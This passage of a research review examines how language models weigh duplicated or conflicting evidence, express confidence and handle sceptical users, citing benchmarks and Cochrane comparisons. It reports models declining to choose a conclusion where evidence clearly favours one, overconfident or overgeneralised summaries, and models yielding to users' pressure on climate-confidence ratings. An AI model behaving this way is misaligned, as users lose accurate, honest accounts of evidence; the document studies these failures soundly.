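Metales and colleagues also tested how copied reports affect whether models accept a claim. They showed four models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reports from different outlets. Three reports instead of one raised the share of claims accepted from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, a small model, and from 21% to 90% for phi4, a larger one. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, could be due to chance.

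A note saying that all the reports reprinted one wire story had little effect on the first two models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, and when "unsure" was an option, it chose that every time. Although the claims were false, this was an overcorrection, because three copies of a report provide as much evidence as one, and Gemini accepted 64% of the claims when given a single report. The note seems to have made it discount the report altogether.

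All four are older models, and newer ones are not consistently better. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how much the choices of 13 models changed when reports came from independent observations instead of a shared one. The difference was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, but less than one point for the newer GPT-6 Sol. In a separate test, GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' past accuracy completely, so it may not have relied on independence when it could see which source had the better record.

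The way evidence is divided also affects how much it influences a model. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence from one source, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text made it 10 to 33 percentage points more influential. Software that cuts long papers into passages before retrieval could therefore give those papers extra weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it to a claim from a more credible source, though further training reduced this bias by up to 79%.

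The closest test to a meta-analyst's problem uses medical trials. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models a claim, such as that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the main report of a trial that supports it. They then added either a later paper on the same trial or a report of a separate trial. When they asked GPT-5.5 directly which paper came from an independent study, it was right in all ten attempts for each of three drug topics. But when it had to judge the combined evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts on each topic, though it had no trouble with exact repeats.

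Telling GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial, and supplying the trial identifiers, mostly solved the problem. On two further topics its errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error every time with or without the instruction. The experiment shows that the failure happens, but it covered too few topics to show how often. Cochrane's reviewers already link all the reports of a study before pooling results, and a model could do the same using trial registration numbers where papers give them.

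Telling a model to count each source once can also make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues gave models two sources with three reports each. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the models were told how strongly the errors within a source were correlated. If the errors are independent, three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports. They count as 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and one at 1. With independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their probabilities moved about 0.2 away from the correct ones because they discarded good evidence. The instruction hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the errors were independent and helped it when the reports were pure copies.

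A follow-up paper on the same trial often falls between these cases. It adds nothing about the result the main paper reported, but it may contain two more years of data on the same patients. A model should use that data without counting the paper as a second trial.

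## How models express confidence now: calibration and hedging

A model that has weighed the trials correctly still has to convey how sure it is. Researchers judge how well it does this by its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often its statements are true. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 50 medical claims and 40 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are true, it is overconfident.

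A model can be calibrated without knowing much, so researchers also use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose three models assess the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true.

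| Model | Confidence | True claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% for all 100 | 60 | 0.24 |
| Y | 90% for 60 claims, 15% for the other 40 | 54 and 6 | 0.105 |
| Z | 100% for the same 60 claims, 0% for the other 40 | 54 and 6 | 0.12 |

X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Z sorts the claims exactly as Y does but is overconfident. This overconfidence adds only 0.015 to its Brier score, so Z still does far better than X. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by learning more facts while remaining just as overconfident.

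### Where a confidence figure comes from

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the answer has to be "true" or "false", software can read off the probability of "true". In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's were too, until the training that turned it into an assistant made their calibration much worse. Token probabilities are also harder to use for longer answers, because a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer.

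Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, used token probabilities to measure disagreement between sources. They searched Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for evidence about a claim, had a model label the claim separately using each set of results, and compared the probabilities of the labels it chose. They treat a wide spread in these probabilities as disagreement, but it may only mean that one search found nothing relevant. And if the model is 95% sure that a claim is true from one source and 95% sure that it is false from another, the probabilities match and the method misses the disagreement. The labels were also often wrong. For biomedical claims, Llama 3.3 chose the right one 60% of the time with evidence from PubMed and 43% with evidence from Wikipedia.

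Asking the model for a percentage is simpler. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, in models trained on human feedback, these percentages were usually better calibrated than token probabilities. Results were much worse in 2025 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. The first models tested, all since replaced by newer ones, answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and their stated confidence was typically more than 70 percentage points too high. These results exaggerate the problem because the compilers chose questions that leading models had failed.

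A stated percentage may also differ from the model's token probabilities. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models to rate health claims on a seven-point scale and state their confidence. They then calculated how concentrated the token probabilities were, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the seven ratings) to 1 (all on one rating). A model that puts 70% on one rating and 30% on another gets 0.69, so if it states 95% confidence, the gap is 0.26. The gap was substantial for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and slight for the larger Llama 3.3. Qi and Lerman call this gap miscalibration, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a model with no gap could still be wrong most of the time.

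Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up. In 2024 OpenAI asked its models a set of short factual questions, repeating each one 100 times, and for o1-preview an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues improved the method that year by grouping answers with the same meaning before counting. Repetition exposes guesses well, but a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time.

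Most users see only hedges, such as "may" and "evidence suggests". A hedge rarely shows how much doubt there is or what the doubt is about. "The treatment may help" would fit literature B, where the trials are small, and literature C, where the benefit varies. It would also fit consistent trials that experts distrust.

### One probability, several questions

A perfectly calibrated percentage can still mislead a reader who doesn't know what it is the probability of. The table gives four probabilities for B and C, using the averages and values of τ calculated earlier and treating the t distribution as a forecast.

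| Question | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average effect positive? | 98% | 98% |
| Will the effect be positive in a new setting? | 98% | 85% |
| Will it be at least 0.20 there? | 81% | 64% |
| Will a new trial with 32 patients per group find a significant benefit? | 26% | 31% |

Someone who asks whether the treatment in C works could get any of the four numbers. A researcher may want the first and a patient the second or third. A vote counter would be predicting the fourth, which is higher for C than for B even though C's treatment is less dependable. This is because the wide variation in C makes very large effects more likely, and a small trial can detect only large effects.

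B's 98% for a new setting also depends on the true τ being zero. If B's true I² were 20%, the figure would fall to 93%.

### Repeated answers are not repeated studies

The spread of a model's repeated answers does not measure the spread of study results. A model asked 100 times whether C's treatment works on average may answer "yes" every time because the average is clearly positive, even though the trials found effects from zero to 0.60. A model might also give varying answers about D, whose trials barely differ, because the question is vague or the model's recall of the field is poor.

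*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared different models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and those that scored above 60% still disagreed on 16% to 38%. The prompts were fixed and the models always gave their most probable answer, so the disagreement came from differences between the models rather than random variation.

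Yang and Wang then re-analysed a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools. The estimated effect on the children's writing was 0.44 when humans graded their essays. When eight models graded the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. We could calculate a standard deviation from those eight estimates, but it would not be τ, because there was only one trial. It would measure how much the graders differ, not whether the programme works better in some schools than in others. Averaging the eight estimates wouldn't recover the human result either, since all of them were below it.

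A model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much its errors will distort an estimate. Yang and Wang ran a simulation in which the true effect was 1.0. The estimate was 0.62 with a grader that made random errors and was right 85% of the time. It was 0.37 and 1.43 with two graders that were right about 94% of the time but made more errors in one treatment group.

### The same answer with more or less evidence behind it

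A and B have the same pooled estimate, 0.30, but A's is based on far more data. If a new trial with a standard error of 0.05 finds 0.20, pooling it with the earlier trials lowers B's estimate to 0.22 but A's only to 0.29. A model that has stored only the 0.30 can't calculate how far to revise it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models keep track of how much evidence is behind a belief. They used a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. If every chance is equally likely at first, and we have seen k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

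$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% prediction of heads. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first prediction rises to 70% and the second to 57%. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is equivalent to.

To measure how much weight models give earlier evidence, they showed nine open models some earlier coin tosses, either as the full sequence or as a count, followed by 16 new tosses. They then asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. If the earlier tosses influence the estimate four times as much as the 16 new ones, they are worth 64 tosses. When there were 64 earlier tosses, an ideal observer would give both the sequence and the count a weight of 64. Across the models, the sequence was worth between 20 and 53 tosses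 and the count between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion. In the smaller models, a count was worth a few dozen tosses whether it covered eight tosses or 64.

Writing the counts down as part of the reasoning largely solved the problem. The models then gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight again from the text. This suggests that a model answering a question about trials should write out the number of studies and their standard errors before it answers or updates a conclusion. The coin-toss results can't predict exactly how well that would work. The written numbers must also be right, since the models followed wrong counts too.

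The quality of new evidence should matter as well as its quantity. Qi and Lerman ran an experiment on 12 health claims with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. They had each model write a counter-claim to its own position, then attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and to one of four kinds of study, from a small pilot to a multi-site randomised trial. All four models largely held their positions on clearly false claims, but shifted on claims that overstated a real effect or put a reasonable point in absolute terms. Even when the study was weak, a more authoritative source shifted their positions further.

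Qi and Lerman measure persuadability by dividing the shift in a model's rating by the product of two levels, one for the source and one for the evidence, each numbered from one to four. A one-point shift after a Reddit user's pilot study scores 1, while a four-point shift after a large trial from the World Health Organization scores only 0.25. A high score can therefore mean that weak evidence easily sways a model, but a low score doesn't show that the model responds sensibly to strong evidence. Persuadability correlated only weakly (0.18) with the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities in Qwen, and not detectably in Llama.

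### Hedges that disappear in summaries

Models also have to convey other people's doubts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some participants becomes one about people in general; changing "reduced" to "reduces"; and turning a result into a recommendation. If a model summarised C's results as "the treatment reduces symptoms", it would omit that the benefit ranged from none to large.

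The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of several models' summaries of them, that contain at least one broad conclusion. All these models are now old.

| Text | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
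| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking models for accuracy usually made the problem worse, though not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, seemed to help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarise articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds ratio for broad generalisations in the models' summaries, relative to the experts', was 4.85, with a confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. In their abstract, they call the models' summaries "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean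 that 68% of the models' summaries did, making them a little over twice as likely to contain one. The comparison also included only versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek, so it left out Claude, which overgeneralised least.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures faithfulness to wording, not exaggeration. Grawitch argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that the discussion sections of the same papers routinely generalise, and that readers expect a summary to interpret somewhat. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, since they did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. But the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also wrote summaries, and these did not differ significantly from the original articles. Wording also matters more for reporting disagreement than Grawitch allows, because a reader who sees only "reduces symptoms" can't tell how many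 trials found a reduction, or in whom.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably produce the same generalizations. That is mildly encouraging, but the test used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own. Because that article is about overgeneralization, it may have led the models to generalize less.

### What developers ask for

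OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, asked models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It recommended everyday qualifiers such as "I think" over percentages, unless the user asks for numbers. That makes answers easier to read, but a user who doesn't know to ask won't learn whether "probably" means 65% or 95%. On disputed topics, it asked models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they did for albumin in 1998.

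The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec also differ in force. A user has to override a "user-level" rule explicitly, while a "guideline" can give way to context. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed review of the February 2025 version, lists objectivity as a user-level rule and expressing uncertainty as a guideline, so a model could drop its hedges more easily than its neutrality.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Objectivity remains a strong default. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users and developers can request a particular viewpoint,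 but a model should not adopt one because it guesses they would like it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's equivalent relies more on character and judgment than on ranked rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, want Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to follow the evidence even when it conflicts with an official scientific body's position. They ask for balanced information on contested questions, but rule out false balance and want Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes their argument that honesty becomes more important as AI gains influence, because people need to be able to trust what it tells them.

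Anthropic's rule gives a model more room to depart from a medical guideline, which also makes mistakes about heterogeneity or publication bias more serious. But calibration alone doesn't determine which probability a model should report. If a model gave only the 98% for C, its confidence about the average effect would be right, but a patient could easily mistake that figure for her own chance of benefiting.

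Models don't always follow the rules published for them. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. Those rates cover every rule about text, so they give little indication of how well the models express uncertainty. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the revised Model Spec.

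## What models do with conflicting studies and with settled science

A model can misreport the state of research by describing a real disagreement as settled or a settled question as open. Researchers usually test for these errors separately. For the first, they give a model conflicting studies and grade its answer. For the second, they ask about something scientists agree on, such as the cause of global warming, in a prompt where the user expresses doubt.

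### Four states of the evidence

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, from November 2026, is a detailed test of the first kind. The researchers started with a database of relationships that software had extracted from PubMed abstracts. They picked pairs, such as a drug and a gene, for which at least two papers reported a positive relationship and at least two a negative one, then turned each pair into a question with two to four abstracts attached. An AI agent sorted the questions by how the abstracts relate to each other, and two reviewers checked a sample of 5,000. After that check and a final automatic filter, 3,602 questions remained.

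| State | Meaning | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The findings agree or complement one another | Interferon can cause a shortage of white blood cells, and adding the drug matrine lowers that risk | 1,440 |
| Apparent conflict | The findings seem opposed, but the conditions of the studies explain why | Oxidised LDL makes artery muscle cells release more of a protein, and the opposing finding comes from another cell type | 901 |
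| Substantive conflict | The findings are opposed, and nothing in the abstracts reconciles them | Some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, and others that it inhibits it | 780 |
| Insufficient evidence | The abstracts do not address the question | The question is how sodium affects prolactin, but the abstracts cover only how prolactin affects sodium | 481 |

In meta-analytic terms, a moderator explains an apparent conflict, while a substantive conflict has no known explanation. None of the four states covers differences due to chance. If two abstracts from invented literature B reported "significantly improved" and two reported "no significant difference", reviewers could call them compatible or in substantive conflict, depending on how they read the second phrase. The instructions did include a warning to models that a non-significant result doesn't establish a zero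 effect.

Eight models first had to classify each set of abstracts. On average, they correctly classified 80.5% of the compatible sets and 76.7% of the insufficient ones, but only 47.8% of the apparent conflicts and 50.6% of the substantive ones. Their errors mostly understated conflicts. The models mistook 29.7% of the apparent conflicts for compatible findings, and they classed 34.9% of the substantive ones as merely apparent. In the second kind of error, a model treated a difference between the studies, such as the dose or the species, as the explanation for the conflict when the reviewers thought it was not.

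### Refusing to choose

The models then answered the questions and had about 60 words for the main conclusion. For substantive conflicts, the compilers wanted one preferred conclusion, with the opposing findings listed as limitations. Another model judged whether each conclusion matched the reviewers'. The table shows the results when the prompt named the state and explained how to handle it. The last column covers substantive conflicts where the model's conclusion did not match the reviewers'.

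| Model | States recognised | Matched reviewers, compatible | Matched reviewers, substantive conflict | Failures where the model preferred no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59% | 85% | 12% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62% | 89% | 4% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50% | 84% | 7% | 81% |
| MedGemma-27B | 57% | 86% | 11% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62% | 92% | 10% | 74% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 75% | 95% | 13% | 63% |
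| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79% | 96% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78% | 92% | 34% | 32% |

Agreement on substantive conflicts ranged from 4.10% to 33.85%. Medical training made little difference. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, did slightly better than the original but worse overall than Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model a third of its size.

Naming the state barely raised the share of substantive conflicts on which models matched the reviewers, from 12.9% to 13.8%. Models picked a side more often, and the share of answers that made a justified choice rose from 6.3% to 17.1%. But more answers also gave reasons that the abstracts didn't support, or chose a conclusion and then withdrew it when discussing limitations.

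The compilers had an AI model diagnose the 5,376 answers that failed on substantive conflicts. It classified 69.16% as giving no preferred conclusion, 15.16% as preferring one that an abstract supported but the reviewers had not chosen, and only 1.49% as misreading the evidence. By contrast, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, took a defensible side in about 62% of the conflicts. It matched the reviewers on 264 questions and chose a different but supported conclusion on 216 more.

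The compilers also had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B make a table of each study's conditions and findings before answering. This used about 2.4 times as much text and didn't improve the answers, whereas writing down the counts largely solved the problem in the coin-toss experiments described earlier. The tables may not have helped because they recorded species, dose, timing and outcome but had no column for sample size or standard error, so the model had little basis for weighing the studies.

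### Where the reference answers came from

A low score on this benchmark doesn't always mean a bad answer, because the judge is told to fail any answer that declines to choose, even if declining is scientifically defensible. The compilers partly justify this rule by keeping only conflicts where the reviewers thought one conclusion was clearly better supported. A high score would therefore show that a model can settle lopsided conflicts, but not that it can recognise evenly balanced ones.

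The reference answers also have a weakness. A formula nominated them, and the reviewers then checked them against the abstracts. In the formula, each abstract starts with a strength of 0.65 for original research or 0.62 for a review, plus up to 0.02 for a highly ranked journal. The formula adds the strengths of the abstracts that support a conclusion and subtracts those of the abstracts that oppose it. Because the starting strengths are almost equal, this is close to vote counting, although the compilers told the models that the number of studies is not a sufficient reason to prefer a side. When two abstracts oppose two others, the nomination could depend on a journal's ranking. A review also starts slightly below a single study, even if it combines dozens of studies.

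A question about how a variant of the MTHFR gene affects the risk of colorectal cancer shows how this can go wrong. The reference answer is that the variant raises the risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis among the supplied abstracts, and this counted as a failure. Unless that meta-analysis had a serious flaw, most meta-analysts would prefer Gemini's answer.

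The test conditions probably lowered the models' scores too. The models received only abstracts, which often omit the numbers needed to weigh a study. The compilers switched off reasoning for the two Qwen models and GPT-6.1 Terra and set it to the minimum for Gemini. The scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded 144 answers to substantive conflicts, it accepted 34, while the original judge accepted 21. Even so, most of the models' failures were refusals to choose, which don't depend on whether the reference answer was right.

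### Rewarding answers that acknowledge conflict

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, reward nearly the opposite behaviour. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and labels each retrieved document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. It then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that have documents on both sides:

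$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{claims with both supporting and contradicting documents}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The second is the average share of documents that contradict a claim, out of those that take a side:

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{D_j^-}{D_j^+ + D_j^-}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, and $D_j^+$ and $D_j^-$ are the numbers of documents that support and contradict claim $j$. In one example, four of an answer's six claims have both supporting and contradicting documents, so CS-C is 0.67, and CS-R is 0.38. Older measures would give that answer a perfect score because at least one document supports each claim.

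The method rewards qualified answers because it counts a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of that claim. For example, documents about severe allergies contradict the claim that everyone should get vaccinated. But they support part of the claim that most people should, with exceptions for severe allergies, so no documents count against the qualified claim.

The labels are fairly accurate. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the 1,280 conflicts in a test set of 2,293 items, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from web pages that disagreed. About half the claims in the reports had pages both supporting and contradicting them, and telling the models to hedge barely changed that share. For GPT-5.4 Mini, CS-C fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with a brief instruction and to 0.502 with detailed rules.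 For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 0.539 to 0.558.

The scoring may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed rules lead models to attribute each finding to its source. A sentence such as "one trial found a large benefit and another found none" is then scored as two claims, each contradicted by a document. But that sentence describes literature C well, so the score can penalise a model for reporting disagreement clearly.

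The method helps a little when used as feedback. Liu and colleagues tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and let each model reconsider its answer after seeing which claims were in conflict. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. A general instruction to weigh the evidence produced some of the same gain, and the conflict feedback added 0.8 to 2.2 points beyond that. The feedback also caused some new errors. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. It then changed its answer because four of the retrieved pages included the claim that chewing it was illegal too.

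### The fault of vote counting returns

The Singapore error happened because the method counts documents without weighting them by quality or precision. To show the effect, we score the claim "the treatment reduces symptoms" against the six trials in each invented literature, assuming that each trial has one document and that "no significant difference" counts as contradicting the claim.

| Literature | Supporting | Contradicting | CS-R | I² |
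|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0% |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 96% |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 89% |

B gets the worst score and C looks nearly unanimous, just as in a vote count. CS-C doesn't distinguish B from C, because both have documents on each side. If the labelling model instead treated non-significant results as irrelevant, B would show no conflict, so the score depends heavily on how the model labels those results.

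The answer "The findings are mixed" would score well on ConflictScore, because every document supports part of it, but it would fail the biomedical benchmark on any substantive conflict. A meta-analyst would agree with one test or the other, depending on the evidence.

For B, the meta-analyst would want a decision, because the pooled estimate is clearly above zero. A decision is also right when a large randomised trial contradicts a preliminary study. One of the biomedical questions involves such a conflict, and models often put the comparison between the two studies in their list of limitations instead of using it to decide.

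The best answer for C both commits to an average benefit and reports that the benefit ranged from none to large. The biomedical benchmark might accept this, since it allows a preferred conclusion with uncertainty attached. But if every estimate in C were 0.30 lower, the average effect would be zero, with some trials showing a clear benefit and others clear harm. Unless the trials on one side were badly run, choosing a side would then be a mistake, and acknowledging both, which ConflictScore favors, would be right.

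### Matching Cochrane's conclusions

Systematic reviews are a better standard for the right answer, because reviewers pool the estimates and assess the quality of each study. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 25 models the studies behind each one. The models had to classify an outcome as higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or else classify the effect as uncertain or the data as insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60%. Clinicians working under time pressure scored higher, but still below 75%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

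One of the errors involves a real example of literature B. Three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". Cochrane's reviewers pooled the trials and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%.

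Models can also give a definite answer when the evidence is uncertain. Two studies examined whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients with a fungal infection. One found a significantly higher risk and the other found no significant difference, but a model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the intervals were wide, and the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received. Models did worst on uncertain conclusions like this one, which Polzak and colleagues attribute to a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. Prompting models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem.

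Accuracy also depended on how well the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study, read alone, led to the review's conclusion, and on 41% of those where none did. The second group contains the cases where pooling and scepticism matter most. But the true gap is probably smaller, because DeepSeek V3 also did the individual readings that determined the groups. Its misreadings moved questions into the second group and could then make it answer them incorrectly.

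The order of the studies could also affect a model's answer, for instance if the model gives more weight to the first or last study it reads. Polzak and colleagues shuffled the studies for their best models and found no significant change in accuracy. This is mildly reassuring, but individual answers could still have changed if as many became right as became wrong.

These models rarely gave uncertain answers, whereas those in the biomedical benchmark usually did. The format probably explains part of the difference, because a 60-word answer can report that findings are mixed, while a choice among five options has to be more definite. The two tests also used different models and questions. Still, the models in the biomedical benchmark gave uncertain answers when the reviewers thought one side was clearly stronger, and these models gave definite answers on weak evidence. A model that weighed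 the studies properly would give a definite answer in the first case and an uncertain one in the second.

### False balance

On settled questions, presenting both sides can mislead more than choosing one. The best-known evidence is a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff of how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Readers may conclude from this balance, which journalists normally regard as fair, that scientists are evenly divided, when the 2009 survey mentioned earlier found that nearly all climate specialists agreed.

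False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as if they had comparable support. A model that learns to acknowledge every conflict among its sources could easily do this. Liu and colleagues concede that ConflictScore treats all documents alike, so a single conspiracy website among ten retrieved pages can make a plain statement about vaccine safety count as "in conflict". When they had a model assess the documents' trustworthiness first, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

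Few studies measure false balance in models on its own. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study that checked chatbots' answers for it. The researchers also graded accuracy and completeness, and designed the prompts to strain the chatbots, so the figure in the title doesn't measure how common false balance is in ordinary use.

### Users who express doubt

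Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether a sceptical user pushes a model towards false balance. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three small open models that are now old. Cheon asked them about established facts and common myths on climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying the user's tone from neutral to strongly sceptical. In the 135,000 answers, software then counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or gave both sides equal standing.

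None of the models shifted toward false balance in single exchanges. On climate, Llama used about three times as many consensus phrases with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one, but no more hedging or false-balance phrases. Qwen's consensus phrases increased less, and Mistral's hardly changed. Counting phrases is crude, so Cheon also had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge found the answer to the sceptical user more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, a clear but modest effect.

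Scepticism from the user made Llama assert the scientific consensus more often in response to climate myths, but slightly less often in response to vaccine myths. Cheon calls the vaccine response a weaker rebuttal. It may be, though a model can also correct a vaccine myth by explaining the evidence without mentioning the consensus. Qwen responded to doubts about vaccines much as it did to doubts about climate, so not all models share this weakness.

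Cheon also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A simple classifier used them to identify whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical, and it was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral may therefore have seemed steady because its activations reflected the user's doubt only weakly.

The results were different in longer conversations. After five turns of growing scepticism, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. Qwen became less firm overall, and even Mistral started to react. These results are based on only a few questions, but they suggest that tests that use single exchanges can miss a problem.

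### Users who push back

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) applied more direct pressure in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They asked nineteen open models to give the confidence ratings for 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, an official review of climate science. Its authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. In some conditions the user argued for a rating at the wrong end of the scale by stating a belief, questioning the correct rating or citing other researchers.

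Many of the models became less accurate under pressure from the user. When they were given only the claim, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% if the user cited researchers, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell less when the user cited researchers, but it dropped from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% with or without an appeal to researchers. This probably doesn't show robustness, because the assessment rates 53.9% of the claims "high" and a model that always gave that answer would score almost the same. Even without pressure from the user, none of these models did much better than that.

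The table shows what happened when the user cited researchers and the models also saw more of the assessment's text.

| Model | Claim only | With supporting evidence | With research gaps as well | With the explanation of confidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
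| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

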